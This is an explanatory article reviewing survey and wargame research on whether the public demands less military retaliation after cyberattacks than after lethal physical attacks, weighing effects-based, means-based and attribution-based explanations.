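# Public demand for retaliation after cyberattacks and after lethal physical attacks

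## What is being compared and how demand for retaliation is measured

A cyberattack is an operation through computer networks that disrupts, corrupts, steals or destroys. A physical attack, which military writers call kinetic, uses explosives, missiles, armed people or other direct force. When researchers describe such attacks to the public and ask how the government should respond, they generally find less demand for military retaliation after a cyberattack that kills nobody than after a physical attack that kills. Political scientists still disagree about why. The research is recent, and Kreps and Das (2017) believed that their paper, *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, was the first study of public attitudes to the subject.

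### Two differences at once

A bombing that kills thirty people and a hack that freezes a payment network for a week differ in both weapon and harm, which researchers call the means and effects of an attack. Comparing only these two cases can show how much public demand for retaliation differs, but not how much of that difference comes from the means and how much from the effects.

Four cases are needed to separate the effect of the method of attack, cyber or physical, from the effect of deaths. In the first, a bomb derails a train and kills passengers. In the second, hackers derail the same train by seizing control of the signals, and the same number of people die. In the third, saboteurs blow up an unstaffed electrical substation and hurt nobody. In the fourth, malware wrecks the same substation, again without casualties.

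Researchers have studied physical attacks without casualties, such as the substation bombing, the least. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) tested cyber and conventional attacks, each in a lethal and a casualty-free version, but the casualty-free attack was a theft. The lethal attack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten, while in the casualty-free version the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Someone who opposes missile strikes after a theft might still support them after an explosion at a power station, which the experiment did not test. Kreps and Das also left open how the public would respond to cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused few or no deaths, a question they raised in closing.

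Some invented numbers show why the missing cell matters. Suppose a survey found these levels of support for military strikes:

| Invented figures | People die | Nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | 60% | 45% |
| Cyberattack | 50% | 30% |

Support for retaliation is 60% after a lethal physical attack and 30% after a cyberattack that kills no one, a gap of 30 points. How much of that gap is due to the weapon and how much to the deaths depends on which is changed first. If the weapon is changed first, support falls to 50%, then to 30% when the deaths are removed, so the weapon accounts for a third of the gap (10 points) and the deaths for two thirds (20 points). If the deaths are removed first, support falls to 45%, then to 30% when the weapon is changed, so each accounts for 15 points.

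Both routes are valid. The order matters because switching from bombs to code lowers demand for retaliation by 10 points when people die and by 15 when nobody does, which statisticians call an interaction between the two causes. Averaging the routes would attribute 12.5 points to the means and 17.5 to the deaths, but that split is only a convention. Careful researchers studying the same public could therefore put the effect of cyber means at 10 points if they tested only lethal attacks, or at 15 if they tested only attacks without casualties. A team that tested only cyberattacks, as Kreps and Das did, could measure what deaths add (20 points in the invented table) but not the effect of using code instead of bombs.

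### Retaliation, escalation and the identity of the attacker

Retaliation covers any punishing response, including sanctions, cyber operations and air strikes. A response is an escalation only if it crosses a threshold that the first attack did not cross. The standard example is an air strike in response to a cyberattack. The idea goes back to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described conflict as a ladder with more dangerous rungs toward the top. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) adopts a later version, in which a threshold is whatever at least one participant regards as significant. One government can therefore believe it has responded in proportion while its opponent sees the same response as an escalation.

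Studies use "escalation" and "kinetic" in different ways. Valeriano (2020), in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, counts a more intense and costly cyber reply as escalation within cyberspace, and treats a move from cyber to physical force as a separate kind of escalation. Kreps and Das apply "kinetic" to cyberattacks that kill people, while most of the later literature reserves it for attacks with bombs and bullets.

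A firebreak is a boundary between kinds of weapons that people are reluctant to cross when responding to an attack. The term comes from the strip of cleared ground that stops a forest fire. If a firebreak separates cyber from conventional force, people will answer hacking with hacking or sanctions, and the exchange will tend not to escalate to conventional force.

Attribution is the judgment of who carried out an attack, including how certain that judgment is and how long it took. Deniability is the attacker's ability to disown the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish the two because a victim can be quite sure who attacked and still face a denial. One of their examples is Iran, which denied carrying out the 2019 strikes on Saudi oil installations even though video footage pointed to it. Attribution and deniability both complicate the comparison of the four cases. In practice, it is usually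 less clear who launched a cyberattack than who fired a missile, so a respondent who reads the word "cyberattack" may assume the attacker's identity is uncertain, even if the researcher meant to change only the weapon.

### Vignettes, conjoints and wargames

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments. The researcher writes a short scenario in several versions, assigns each respondent one version at random, and asks everyone the same questions afterward. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and temperament, so differences in their answers come from differences in the text or from chance. Kreps and Das recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market, and varied four features of a cyberattack with two values each, for a total of sixteen versions. The attack hit banks or nuclear power plants, its scale was smaller or larger,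 Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and that assessment had or lacked bipartisan support.

One weakness of this method is that the scenarios differ in more than the number of deaths. People lost savings in the bank version, while in the nuclear version reactor cores melted down, contamination spread, and hundreds or thousands died. Kreps and Das acknowledge that the scenarios differ in kind and call this nearly inevitable in a test of fatalities, but some of what they measured as the effect of deaths may be the effect of the word "meltdown". Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider varied the means of attack in an experiment they describe for Good Authority, a political science site. They presented almost 1,100 Americans with attacks by hackers, by aircraft or by nuclear weapons, and compared cases with the same casualties or the same financial losses, which can isolate the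 effect of the means.

Respondents also imagine details that a scenario leaves out. Shandler and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, in which some watched professionally made fake news broadcasts and a control group watched none. To the researchers' surprise, the control group wanted retaliation as much as the people who saw a broadcast about a lethal bombing. A follow-up with 737 respondents explained this result by showing that people asked about "an attack" with no details had pictured one with many casualties. Researchers who don't state plainly in a vignette that nobody died may therefore be measuring reactions to imagined deaths.

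A conjoint experiment varies many attributes of an attack at once, such as the attacker, target, motive and damage. Each respondent typically sees several attacks, often side by side, each with a random combination of attributes, and rates them or chooses between them. With enough answers, researchers can estimate how much each attribute changes opinion on average across all the combinations. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used this method to study Americans' responses to cyberattacks. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* used a similar method, the discrete-choice experiment, with 2,025 US respondents to estimate how much certainty about the attacker the public requires before it will back economic, diplomatic or military responses.

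Conjoints are good at ranking influences against one another, which a vignette that varies only two or three features cannot do. However, their estimates are averages over whatever combinations of attributes the designer allowed, including some that no real crisis would produce. An average can also hide an interaction like the one in the invented table unless the researcher tests for it. A conjoint that includes only cyberattacks cannot compare them with bombings.

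In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or advisers, receive news of a crisis, argue, choose their moves and face the consequences in the next round. Some designers now run the same game many times with one element changed, which brings it close to an experiment. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) put 580 players through a game that combined cyber operations with nuclear weapons. Wargames can reveal deliberation, second thoughts and fear of the other side's next move, which a five-minute survey does not capture. But when players decide as a team, five people produce only one decision, and a forceful player can sway the whole team. Wargames also measure what people choose when they are playing the government, rather than what the public demands.

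Researchers sometimes pair wargames with surveys. Agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than a larger sample for either one. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes wargames in which players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In the accompanying survey of 800 people, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an escalatory offensive option.

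### Support for what, exactly?

Public support for retaliation depends on which response people are asked about. Kreps and Das asked about several responses separately. Between 76% and 90% of respondents, depending on party, favored economic sanctions against Russia, while between 31% and 36% favored air strikes. Deaths raised support for air strikes by about 32 percentage points but had no effect on support for sanctions or for a cyberattack in return. This may be partly because support for sanctions was already so high that it had little room to rise. A study that asked only about sanctions would have missed the effect of deaths on support for air strikes.

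Shandler and colleagues used an index instead. They began with six items, each on a scale from 1 to 6, then dropped the two nonmilitary ones, which left four items on cyber strikes and missile strikes against military or civilian targets. Averaging several items reduces the noise from any one of them, but it also obscures the difference between support for cyber strikes and support for missile strikes. Someone who strongly favors cyber strikes and wants no missile strikes (6, 6, 1, 1) scores 3.5, the same as someone lukewarm about everything (4, 3, 4, 3). Shandler and colleagues found a drop of roughly 0.4 points for casualty-free cyberattacks, but readers can't tell from the average alone whether support fell for missile strikes, cyber strikes or both.

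After the SolarWinds hack, a breach of US government and company networks that came to light in late 2020, pollsters asked Americans what their country should do. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that among women, 13% supported a physical response, 27% a cyberattack and half sanctions, while 12% opposed any retaliation. Demand for retaliation among women was therefore close to nine in ten if sanctions and cyberattacks count as retaliation, or about one in eight if only a physical response does.

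The response options and how they are scored can even reverse the apparent result. Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a scenario in which attackers inflicted casualties on American soldiers and Somali civilians, by either cyber or armed means. The cadets chose one of eight responses, ranging from doing nothing to a physical operation against a state. The study defined escalation relative to the initial attack, so an armed attack on the insurgents responsible counted as proportionate after an armed attack but as escalation after a cyberattack. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. When responses are ranked by severity instead, cadets were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose the harshest option, a physical strike on a state, after a cyberattack than after an armed one.

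Cadets facing an armed attack by the Iranian army also had no more severe response on the menu, so even random choices would have produced more escalation after cyberattacks. Sukin and Hedgecock checked for this. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents launched a cyberattack, random choice would have produced escalation 43% of the time, and the cadets escalated 54% of the time. When the same group launched an armed attack, the figures were 29% and 9%. The greater tendency to escalate after cyberattacks is therefore real, but it is about the chance of going one step further than the attacker, which is a poor guide to how many people want air strikes.

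### Three explanations

Explanations for the gap in public demand for retaliation between cyberattacks and lethal physical attacks differ on what people are reacting to. On the effects-based view, they react to the harm, above all the deaths, so a cyberattack that killed as many people as a bombing would produce much the same demand for retaliation. On the means-based view, the weapon matters in itself, and people are reluctant to answer a cyberattack with physical force even when it has killed people. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) argue in *Responding to Uncertainty* that covertness matters most. In their account, people hold back when attribution is slow or uncertain, as it often is after a cyberattack, and would also hold back after a bombing that was equally hard to attribute.

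## The view that deaths determine the demand for retaliation

The effects-based view holds that the public demands less retaliation after cyberattacks simply because cyberattacks have almost never killed anyone. The view is appealing partly because it doesn't assume that people react differently to an attack just because it was carried out by computer. It also matches a rule US officials have endorsed, that the response to an attack should be proportionate to its harm, whatever the weapon. Kreps and Das call this the "notion of equivalence". Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that cyber operations would probably count as a use of force if they directly caused death, injury or significant destruction. A year later, a Pentagon task force concluded that the United States should regard a cyberattack like any other attack, and that armed force could be an appropriate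 response. Koh's test covers more than deaths, since a cyberattack that wrecked a power station without hurting anyone could meet it. Kreps and Das tested a narrower version on the public, in which demand for retaliation depends on American deaths.

Shandler and colleagues suggest that deaths might matter so much after a cyberattack in particular because a hack that kills nobody looks like crime rather than terrorism. People rely on an attack's reach and motive when deciding whether to call it terrorism, and they struggle to judge either when there are no deaths and no visible culprit.

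Shandler and colleagues also offer two real cases. In 2020 Israel announced that it had repelled an attempt, reportedly by hackers with ties to Iran, to add chlorine to its water supply. A few years earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that Russian hackers had got into the control rooms of American power plants. Nobody died in either case, and both governments responded mildly, at least in public. They think the public would surely have demanded far more if guards had caught Iranian or Russian agents physically entering the sites. But those agents wouldn't have killed anyone either, so if the public would have demanded more, the reason would be the physical means. The comparison therefore supports the rival view at least as well.

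### Air strikes after a meltdown and after a bank theft

Kreps and Das found the largest effect of deaths. Support for air strikes was 32 points higher in their nuclear scenario than in their bank scenario, in which either hundreds of Americans lost $3 billion or thousands lost $30 billion.

Kreps and Das reported that about a third of respondents overall supported air strikes. If half the respondents read each scenario, a 32-point difference implies roughly 17% support after the bank theft and 49% after the meltdown. Deaths therefore nearly tripled support, yet about half of respondents still didn't back air strikes after a cyberattack that had killed hundreds or thousands of Americans. Kreps and Das suspected that fear of a nuclear-armed opponent lowered support, because respondents mentioned it in their written comments. They had named Russia because of its reported hacking, but they noted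 that its military power made it a hard test, because people who would bomb Russia over a cyberattack would probably bomb a weaker country too.

Deaths affected support for air strikes far more than anything else in the scenario. Bipartisan backing for the intelligence assessment blaming Russia had a smaller effect but on a wider range of responses, raising support for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and air strikes by about 6 points each. Support was about the same whether Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved.

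Making the attack about ten times larger added almost 4 points to support for air strikes, just short of statistical significance. This result fits the effects-based view better if the effect of deaths has a threshold, so that people distinguish sharply between an attack that kills and one that doesn't, but much less between hundreds of deaths and thousands. If demand rose steadily with harm, the increase should have been much larger. The evidence for a threshold is indirect, because the 4 points average the effects of a tenfold larger theft and a tenfold larger nuclear disaster, and the average could mask a real effect of the number of deaths.

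### A derailment and a theft, by cyber or conventional means

Unlike Kreps and Das, Shandler and colleagues (online 2021, print 2022) could compare cyberattacks with conventional ones. Between October 14 and 17, 2018, they recruited 607 Americans, 597 Britons and 644 Israelis through online survey panels. In each country, four of the five groups watched a breaking-news report they believed was real, branded as NBC News, Sky News or Israel's Channel 2. The same presenter read the same script in every country, except for the names of cities and railway companies. The researchers told participants about the deception afterward.

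The report described either the fatal derailment or the credit card theft, which followed an attack on the railway's headquarters. In each case, the attackers used either cyber or conventional means. Respondents then rated their support for missile and cyber strikes from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely").

Average support was 3.42 after the conventional derailment, 3.26 after the cyber derailment, 3.23 after the conventional theft and 3.02 after the cyber theft. All four averages are below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so average support was lukewarm even after the deadliest attack.

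The regression results below show how much support in each group differed from support after the conventional derailment, after adjusting for politics, age, gender and other traits. The p-value in brackets is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Difference from the conventional derailment | All three countries | United States | Britain | Israel |
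|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber derailment | −0.15 (0.079) | +0.05 (0.773) | −0.28 (0.054) | −0.28 (0.059) |
| Conventional theft | −0.17 (0.048) | −0.08 (0.622) | −0.24 (0.107) | −0.21 (0.159) |
| Cyber theft | −0.39 (<0.001) | −0.18 (0.249) | −0.36 (0.016) | −0.63 (<0.001) |
| No broadcast | +0.03 (0.713) | +0.26 (0.086) | −0.16 (0.279) | 0.00 (0.995) |

Shandler and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a lethality threshold, meaning that a cyberattack produces demand for retaliation comparable to that after a conventional attack only if it kills people. Demand was clearly lower after the cyber theft than after the conventional derailment, but it did not differ significantly between the cyber and conventional derailments.

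But a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of equality. In both Britain and Israel, support for retaliation was 0.28 points lower after the cyber derailment than after the conventional one, and each estimate only just missed significance. Averaging the two estimates gives the same difference with a p-value below 0.01. This calculation can't settle the matter, because it is somewhat unfair to drop the American sample after seeing the results. But it suggests that in two of the three countries people supported retaliation less after a lethal cyberattack than after a lethal conventional attack, which is what Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found among Americans in a separate experiment.

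In the same figures, the gap in support is split roughly evenly between the absence of deaths and the use of cyber means. Support is 0.39 points lower for the cyber theft than for the conventional derailment. Switching from derailment to theft first lowers support by 0.17, and then switching to cyber means lowers it by another 0.22. In the other order, switching to cyber means lowers it by 0.15 and switching to theft by another 0.24. When Shandler and colleagues pooled the groups, cyber means lowered support by 0.19 points and the absence of deaths by 0.21.

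If the threshold is specific to cyberattacks, deaths should also matter more after a hack than after a conventional attack. Deaths raised support by 0.24 points after a hack and 0.17 after a conventional attack, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance in groups of about 360 people. The theft lowered support significantly even when the attackers used conventional means. The data therefore fit about as well with a simpler account in which deaths and conventional means each add a similar amount to demand.

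Neither amount is large compared with the differences between respondents, so deaths may change the demand for retaliation but don't determine its level. Women scored 0.38 points lower than men, about the same as the gap between the conventional derailment and the cyber theft. Each step to the right on a seven-point political scale added 0.25 points. Israelis who saw the cyber theft were more hawkish (3.64) than Britons who saw the conventional derailment (2.80).

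#### The American sample

None of the differences among Americans was statistically significant. Shandler and colleagues suggest that Israelis, who live with ongoing conflicts, can more easily imagine whom to strike, and that beliefs about revenge differ between countries. The first idea doesn't explain why Britons responded more than Americans.

Kreps and Das had also recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, and they found a very large effect of deaths. Differences in design probably explain much of the contrast. Kreps and Das described a nuclear disaster with hundreds or thousands of deaths, while the derailment killed seven. They also measured support for air strikes separately, whereas the three-country index averaged missile strikes with cyber strikes, which may have diluted any effect on support for missile strikes. With only about 120 Americans in each group, Shandler and colleagues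 could easily have missed a modest difference.

#### The group that saw no broadcast

The people who watched nothing pictured many casualties and were as hawkish as those who watched the derailment. This supports the effects-based view in one respect, because people who learned that the attackers had only stolen money demanded less retaliation.

None of the experiment's broadcasts raised support for retaliation significantly above the level in the group that saw no broadcast. The results suggest that a casualty-free cyberattack lowers demand for retaliation relative to an imagined massacre, but they don't show that a lethal cyberattack raises demand above its peacetime level.

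#### Theft instead of destruction

A derailment differs from a credit card theft in more than its death toll, because it is also violent, injures people and wrecks a train. Any of these differences could explain why support was higher after the derailment. Shandler and colleagues nevertheless infer that a casualty-free cyberattack on electricity stations would not arouse the demand for strikes that a conventional attack would. They didn't test such a cyberattack, and elsewhere in the paper they write that physical destruction might be enough to arouse that demand.

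Polling gives some reason for caution about that inference. POLITICO's *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war* (2026) reports that majorities in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed that a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids is an act of war. But agreeing that an attack is an act of war falls far short of supporting missile strikes, and many respondents may have assumed that patients die when a hospital shuts down.

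### Anger as the link between attack and retaliation

Shandler and colleagues argue that deaths make people want to strike back by making them angry. People become angry when they believe someone has deliberately done something unjust, and anger makes them want to punish whoever did it. Fear tends to make people want protection instead, such as more surveillance, and can lower support for military action.

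They tested this with mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. One regression estimates how much a broadcast changed anger, measured from 1 to 6. A second estimates how much support for retaliation changes with each point of anger among people who saw the same kind of broadcast. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the broadcast's effect on support for retaliation that passes through anger.

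| Compared with no broadcast | Rise in anger | Support per point of anger | Indirect effect | Total effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.658 | 0.153 | 0.100 | −0.309 |
| Conventional attack | 0.910 | 0.120 | 0.109 | −0.115 |

Both indirect effects are statistically significant and nearly equal, so Shandler and colleagues conclude that anger works in much the same way after cyber and conventional attacks. They also tested anxiety and perceived threat as mediators, but found support only for anger.

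But the total effects in the last column are negative, and the one for conventional attacks is not significant. People who watched a cyberattack were angrier than people who watched nothing, yet they wanted less retaliation. Shandler and colleagues write that anger explains a substantial portion of the increased support after an attack, but their comparison shows no increase. The likely reason is again the group that saw no broadcast, whose members were calm (1.36 on the anger scale) while picturing a massacre. Their answers show that people can want retaliation without being angry when they answer.

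Mediation analysis also depends on a strong assumption, known as sequential ignorability. It assumes that, after adjusting for the traits measured in the survey, the people within a group who become angry are otherwise like those who stay calm. Random assignment doesn't ensure this, because it only makes the groups alike before they watch the broadcast. If some respondents are more combative than others, for example, they would report more anger and also favor more missile strikes, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the effect of their temperament to anger. Shandler and colleagues calculated that an omitted trait would need to be implausibly powerful to erase their result, which supports the direction of the effect more than its estimated size.

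A more basic gap in the argument is that the mediation analysis combines the derailment and the theft, so it never tests whether deaths raise demand *by* raising anger. The published averages allow a rough check. Anger was 0.39 points higher after the cyber derailment than after the cyber theft. At 0.153 points of support per point of anger, that accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.24-point difference in support, or a quarter.

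If anger were the main reason deaths increase support for retaliation, one would also expect support to fall most where anger fell most. Between the conventional derailment and the cyber theft, anger fell by 0.78 points in the United States, 0.64 in Britain and 0.28 in Israel. Support for retaliation fell by 0.26, 0.40 and 0.59 points, in the opposite order, though three countries are too few to prove much.

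The cyber broadcasts described an attacker whom nobody had yet identified, so it is also unclear whom people were angry at. Shandler and colleagues cite research on vicarious retribution, which suggests that angry people become more punitive in general and will support force against groups that merely resemble the culprit.

Researchers need to randomize anger to find out whether it causes demand for retaliation. Wayne (2023) did this in *Terrified or Enraged?* with 5,499 American adults. Most of them read an invented news report about a terrorist attack that had killed at least two Americans. Some then wrote about what angered them about terrorism, others wrote about what frightened or reassured them, and others got no emotional prompt. Among those who read about an attack and got no prompt, 62% reported more anger than fear and 18% reported more fear than anger.

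The anger prompt made people more likely to give punishment as a reason for retaliating, while the fear prompt made them more concerned with stopping the attackers from striking again. Both prompts raised support for retaliation, though the estimate for anger was less certain (p = 0.079). The anger prompt also made people more afraid, so the experiment didn't fully separate the two emotions. Wayne's results therefore strengthen the case that anger contributes to demand for retaliation and weaken the claim that fear does not. Wayne studied only lethal, conventional attacks, so the results don't show how anger affects demand after a cyberattack or when nobody dies.

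### Deaths in an allied country

In the experiments by Kreps and Das and by Shandler and colleagues, the victims were the respondents' compatriots. Gomez and Winger (2024), in *Public opinion and alliance commitments in cybersecurity*, studied attacks on foreigners whom the respondents' country had promised to defend. In December 2022 they gave 1,424 Americans a scenario in which either Russia carried out a destructive cyber operation against Britain or China carried out one against Japan. Half of the respondents read that more than a hundred citizens of the allied country had died, and half read a reminder that the United States and the ally had committed to defend each other.

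Respondents rated two responses, a cyberattack in return and a conventional military operation, on a six-point scale. Both questions included a warning that the aggressor might strike back at the United States in kind.

The deaths had no significant effect on support for either cyber or conventional retaliation. The reminder of the commitment raised support for cyber retaliation, as did the Russian scenario compared with the Chinese one, but neither significantly raised support for conventional retaliation. Overall support was slightly higher for cyber retaliation (3.37) than for conventional retaliation (3.26).

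Gomez and Winger conclude that the public may react strongly to its own dead but less so to an ally's. If so, the effects-based view has to account for who suffers the effects. But they also cite a 2022 experiment by Lindsey Guenther and Paul Musgrave in which deaths did make Americans more willing to help a NATO ally after a cyberattack. In Gomez and Winger's study, the warning that the aggressor might hit back could have dampened the response to deaths. Some respondents who read nothing about a death toll may also have imagined one, as people who saw no broadcast did in the three-country experiment, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups.

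The more respondents knew about cybersecurity, the less positive the effect of the deaths on their support for a retaliatory cyberattack. Gomez and Winger suggest that knowledgeable people may be warier of getting drawn into a severe conflict, or may not have believed the scenario, since no real cyberattack had killed that many people. Disbelief would be a problem for every experiment with a lethal hack, because people who doubt that hackers could have killed anyone will not respond to the deaths as they would to real ones.

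## The view that cyber means lower the demand even when people die

The main evidence for the means-based view is an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, reported in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019). It tested the prediction that, if deaths alone determine the demand for retaliation, Americans who read that an attack killed thousands of people will be equally willing to bomb the attacker whether the weapon was malware, an air strike or a nuclear bomb.

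### The same death toll from three weapons

Each respondent read about one attack on an American power plant. Schneider, in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a 2018 slide presentation, lays out the nine versions. The attackers used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the attack caused economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout. Before the journal article came out, Kreps and Schneider gave Good Authority the following figures for attacks that killed thousands of Americans:

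| Means of attack | Support for retaliatory air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

Support for air strikes was 13 points lower after the lethal cyberattack than after the conventional one, a drop of nearly a quarter. The estimate is rough because only about 120 people read each scenario, but the design avoids two problems in the experiments that favor the effects-based view. Kreps and Das compared a meltdown with a bank theft, whereas these respondents all read about the same kind of target. Shandler and colleagues averaged support for missile strikes and cyber strikes, but this experiment asked about air strikes alone.

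The result conflicts with the lethality threshold, which implies that a cyberattack that killed thousands should produce as much demand for retaliation as a bombing. It is consistent with the weaker claim that deaths raise demand. The cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's study were also less willing to strike a state after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, although both caused casualties.

The economic scenarios matter even more for attacks that kill nobody, because they include physical attacks on infrastructure in which the reported harm is financial, a case that most experiments leave out. Kreps and Schneider wrote in Good Authority that the means of attack also made a difference when the financial losses were the same, but the only percentages they gave there were for attacks that killed thousands. In the three-country experiment by Shandler and colleagues, the gap between cyber and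 conventional means was, if anything, slightly larger after the theft than after the derailment.

### Why people might draw a line between weapons

The idea of a firebreak owes much to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. He asked how people coordinate when they can't communicate. Students who had to meet in New York without agreeing on a place were likely to choose Grand Central Station, because each expected the others to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. It has to stand out from the alternatives, but it doesn't have to be the best.

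Enemies who want to keep a war limited face a similar problem, since they have to settle on a stopping point without negotiating. The amount of damage is a poor limit because nothing sets $3 billion of damage apart from $4 billion. A river or a type of weapon works better because everyone can see whether someone has crossed the river or used the weapon. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. The United States can build nuclear weapons less powerful than its largest conventional explosives, yet governments regard using even one as a drastic step, partly because there would be no obvious place to stop afterward.

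In *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, Henry Farrell and Charles Glaser (2017) apply this reasoning to hacking. They begin with the effects-based view, under which the victims of a flooded valley should care little whether an enemy sabotaged the dam with code or explosives. They then imagine a cyberattack that stops trading on the New York Stock Exchange for weeks. The United States responds by bombing the business district of the attacker's capital, hurting nobody and destroying property worth exactly what the cyberattack cost. On the effects-based view the two sides are even, but Farrell and Glaser expect that most governments would see the bombing as a substantial escalation.

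The bombs in the example also do physical damage that everyone can see, so the example changes more than the weapon. Farrell and Glaser therefore consider five lines that people might draw between attacks. The table below shows what each line implies for three cyberattacks. "Yes" means that people who drew only that line would treat the cyberattack like a bombing with the same cost, death toll and kind of target.

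| Where people draw the line | Hack wrecks a power plant and kills | Hack wrecks an unstaffed substation | Hack freezes a stock exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber or physical means | No | No | No |
| Physical damage or none | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easily visible damage or not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Military or civilian target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths or no deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the view that the public treats cyber and physical means differently predicts weaker demand for retaliation when hackers, rather than physical attackers, wreck a power plant and kill people. The 13-point gap is therefore better evidence for this view than the stock exchange example. The evidence would be stronger if every respondent had pictured the hackers destroying something. Kreps and Schneider wrote that deaths from a cyberattack might come days later, after a power grid or water supply had failed.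 A respondent who imagined a long blackout may have been reacting to the lack of visible destruction rather than the use of a computer.

Farrell and Glaser themselves doubt that people draw a general line between cyber and physical attacks. They cite reports that Israel used a cyberattack to disable Syrian radar during an air raid, and suspect that few people would consider it escalatory to bomb a comparable military system in response. This doesn't contradict the survey, which described an attack on a civilian power plant. People could be reluctant to bomb in response to hacks on civilian targets but not on military ones.

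Schelling's reasoning also does not favor the means-based view. The difference between no deaths and one death is as clear as the difference between code and explosives, so lethality could be a focal point too. Which line people draw is an empirical question. Farrell and Glaser offer their intuitions as a starting point and say that others may not share them.

Any threshold around cyber weapons is also probably weaker than the one around nuclear weapons. Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists what makes a threshold strong, including treaties with penalties, agreed definitions, a long precedent, and actions that are overt and have direct effects. Cyberattacks fall short on most of these. Schneider's escalation ladder places cyber operations with purely virtual effects near sanctions and diplomacy, but the position of those with violent effects is uncertain. The threshold therefore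 has the least support in cases such as a cyberattack that kills thousands.

#### Two results a firebreak doesn't explain

Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, reports that many of Kreps and Schneider's respondents wouldn't endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an air strike. They often feared that the United States, which depends on the internet more than its adversaries do, would suffer more in a long exchange. If so, part of their restraint came from fear of the next cyberattack, which would reduce support for retaliating by any means. A firebreak should reduce support for air strikes after a cyberattack but not for a cyberattack in return.

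The figure for nuclear attacks is also hard to explain with a firebreak. An air strike crosses no new threshold after either a conventional or a nuclear attack, yet support was 7 points higher after the nuclear one. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, people were reacting to something other than a threshold, such as horror at the use of nuclear weapons or what their use implies about the attacker. Reactions to cyber weapons may also have causes other than a threshold.

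### Reasons for holding back after a lethal hack

Kreps and Schneider also asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words, and the replies showed that cyberattacks affected them quite differently from physical attacks. The researchers suggested that Americans may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11 because the ones they knew had disrupted websites, payments and elections without directly killing anyone. Other possible reasons they gave were that a cyberattack is harder to trace than an air strike, that its deaths would come later, and that it may be less frightening without bombs or bullets.

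These reasons don't all support the means-based view. Difficulty in tracing the attacker fits the view that doubt about the culprit explains the gap. Delayed deaths and a lack of visible violence are differences in the attack's effects, so both are compatible with a broad effects-based view. The inability to imagine a lethal cyberattack is closest to a reaction to cyber means themselves, but it may also mean that respondents didn't fully believe the scenario.

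The suggestion about fear fits Wayne's finding that prompting fear of terrorism raised support for retaliation. It is less clear why an attack that killed thousands would fail to frighten people just because it began with malware. The news would cover the funerals extensively in either case. Cyberattacks can also kill in different ways, and a weaker emotional response seems more likely if the victims died gradually in hospitals without power than if a hacked plant exploded.

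### What people infer from the word "cyberattack"

A more serious objection to the means-based view is that changing the weapon in a scenario also changes what respondents believe about the details it leaves out. Survey methodologists call this a failure of information equivalence. Two groups may read the same death toll and still imagine different events.

People may infer from the means of attack who was responsible. Few attackers could bomb an American power plant from the air, and fewer still could use a nuclear weapon, while a hacker could be a foreign officer, a criminal or a teenager. Air strikes make more sense against a government than against a criminal gang whose location is unknown. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found that support for retaliation was lower when there was less certainty about the attacker. In Good Authority's *Are cyber-operations a U.S. retaliatory option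 for the Saudi oil field strikes* (2019), Schneider lists difficulty of detection and attribution among the features that make cyber operations less escalatory. Cyber operations usually have these features, but a scenario can remove them.

Respondents may also infer that the attacker had less hostile intentions. A pilot who bombs a power plant presumably means to destroy it, but a hacker may cause far more damage than planned. According to Farrell and Glaser, this can happen because the target's software is complex, malicious code can spread to connected computers, and a local failure can cascade through a power grid. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear complex, also infected many computers that had nothing to do with it. Someone who reads that a cyberattack killed thousands could reasonably suspect that the attackers had wanted only a blackout. But the death toll might instead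 make respondents think the harm was intended. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites research showing that Americans tend to regard heavy collateral damage from a strike as intentional.

People may also judge from the weapon whether more attacks are coming. Bombers over the United States would mean that a war had begun and that more bombers might follow. A cyberattack may look like a single event, especially if it relied on a software flaw that engineers can now fix. If people support air strikes partly to stop further attacks, they have less reason to support them after a cyberattack.

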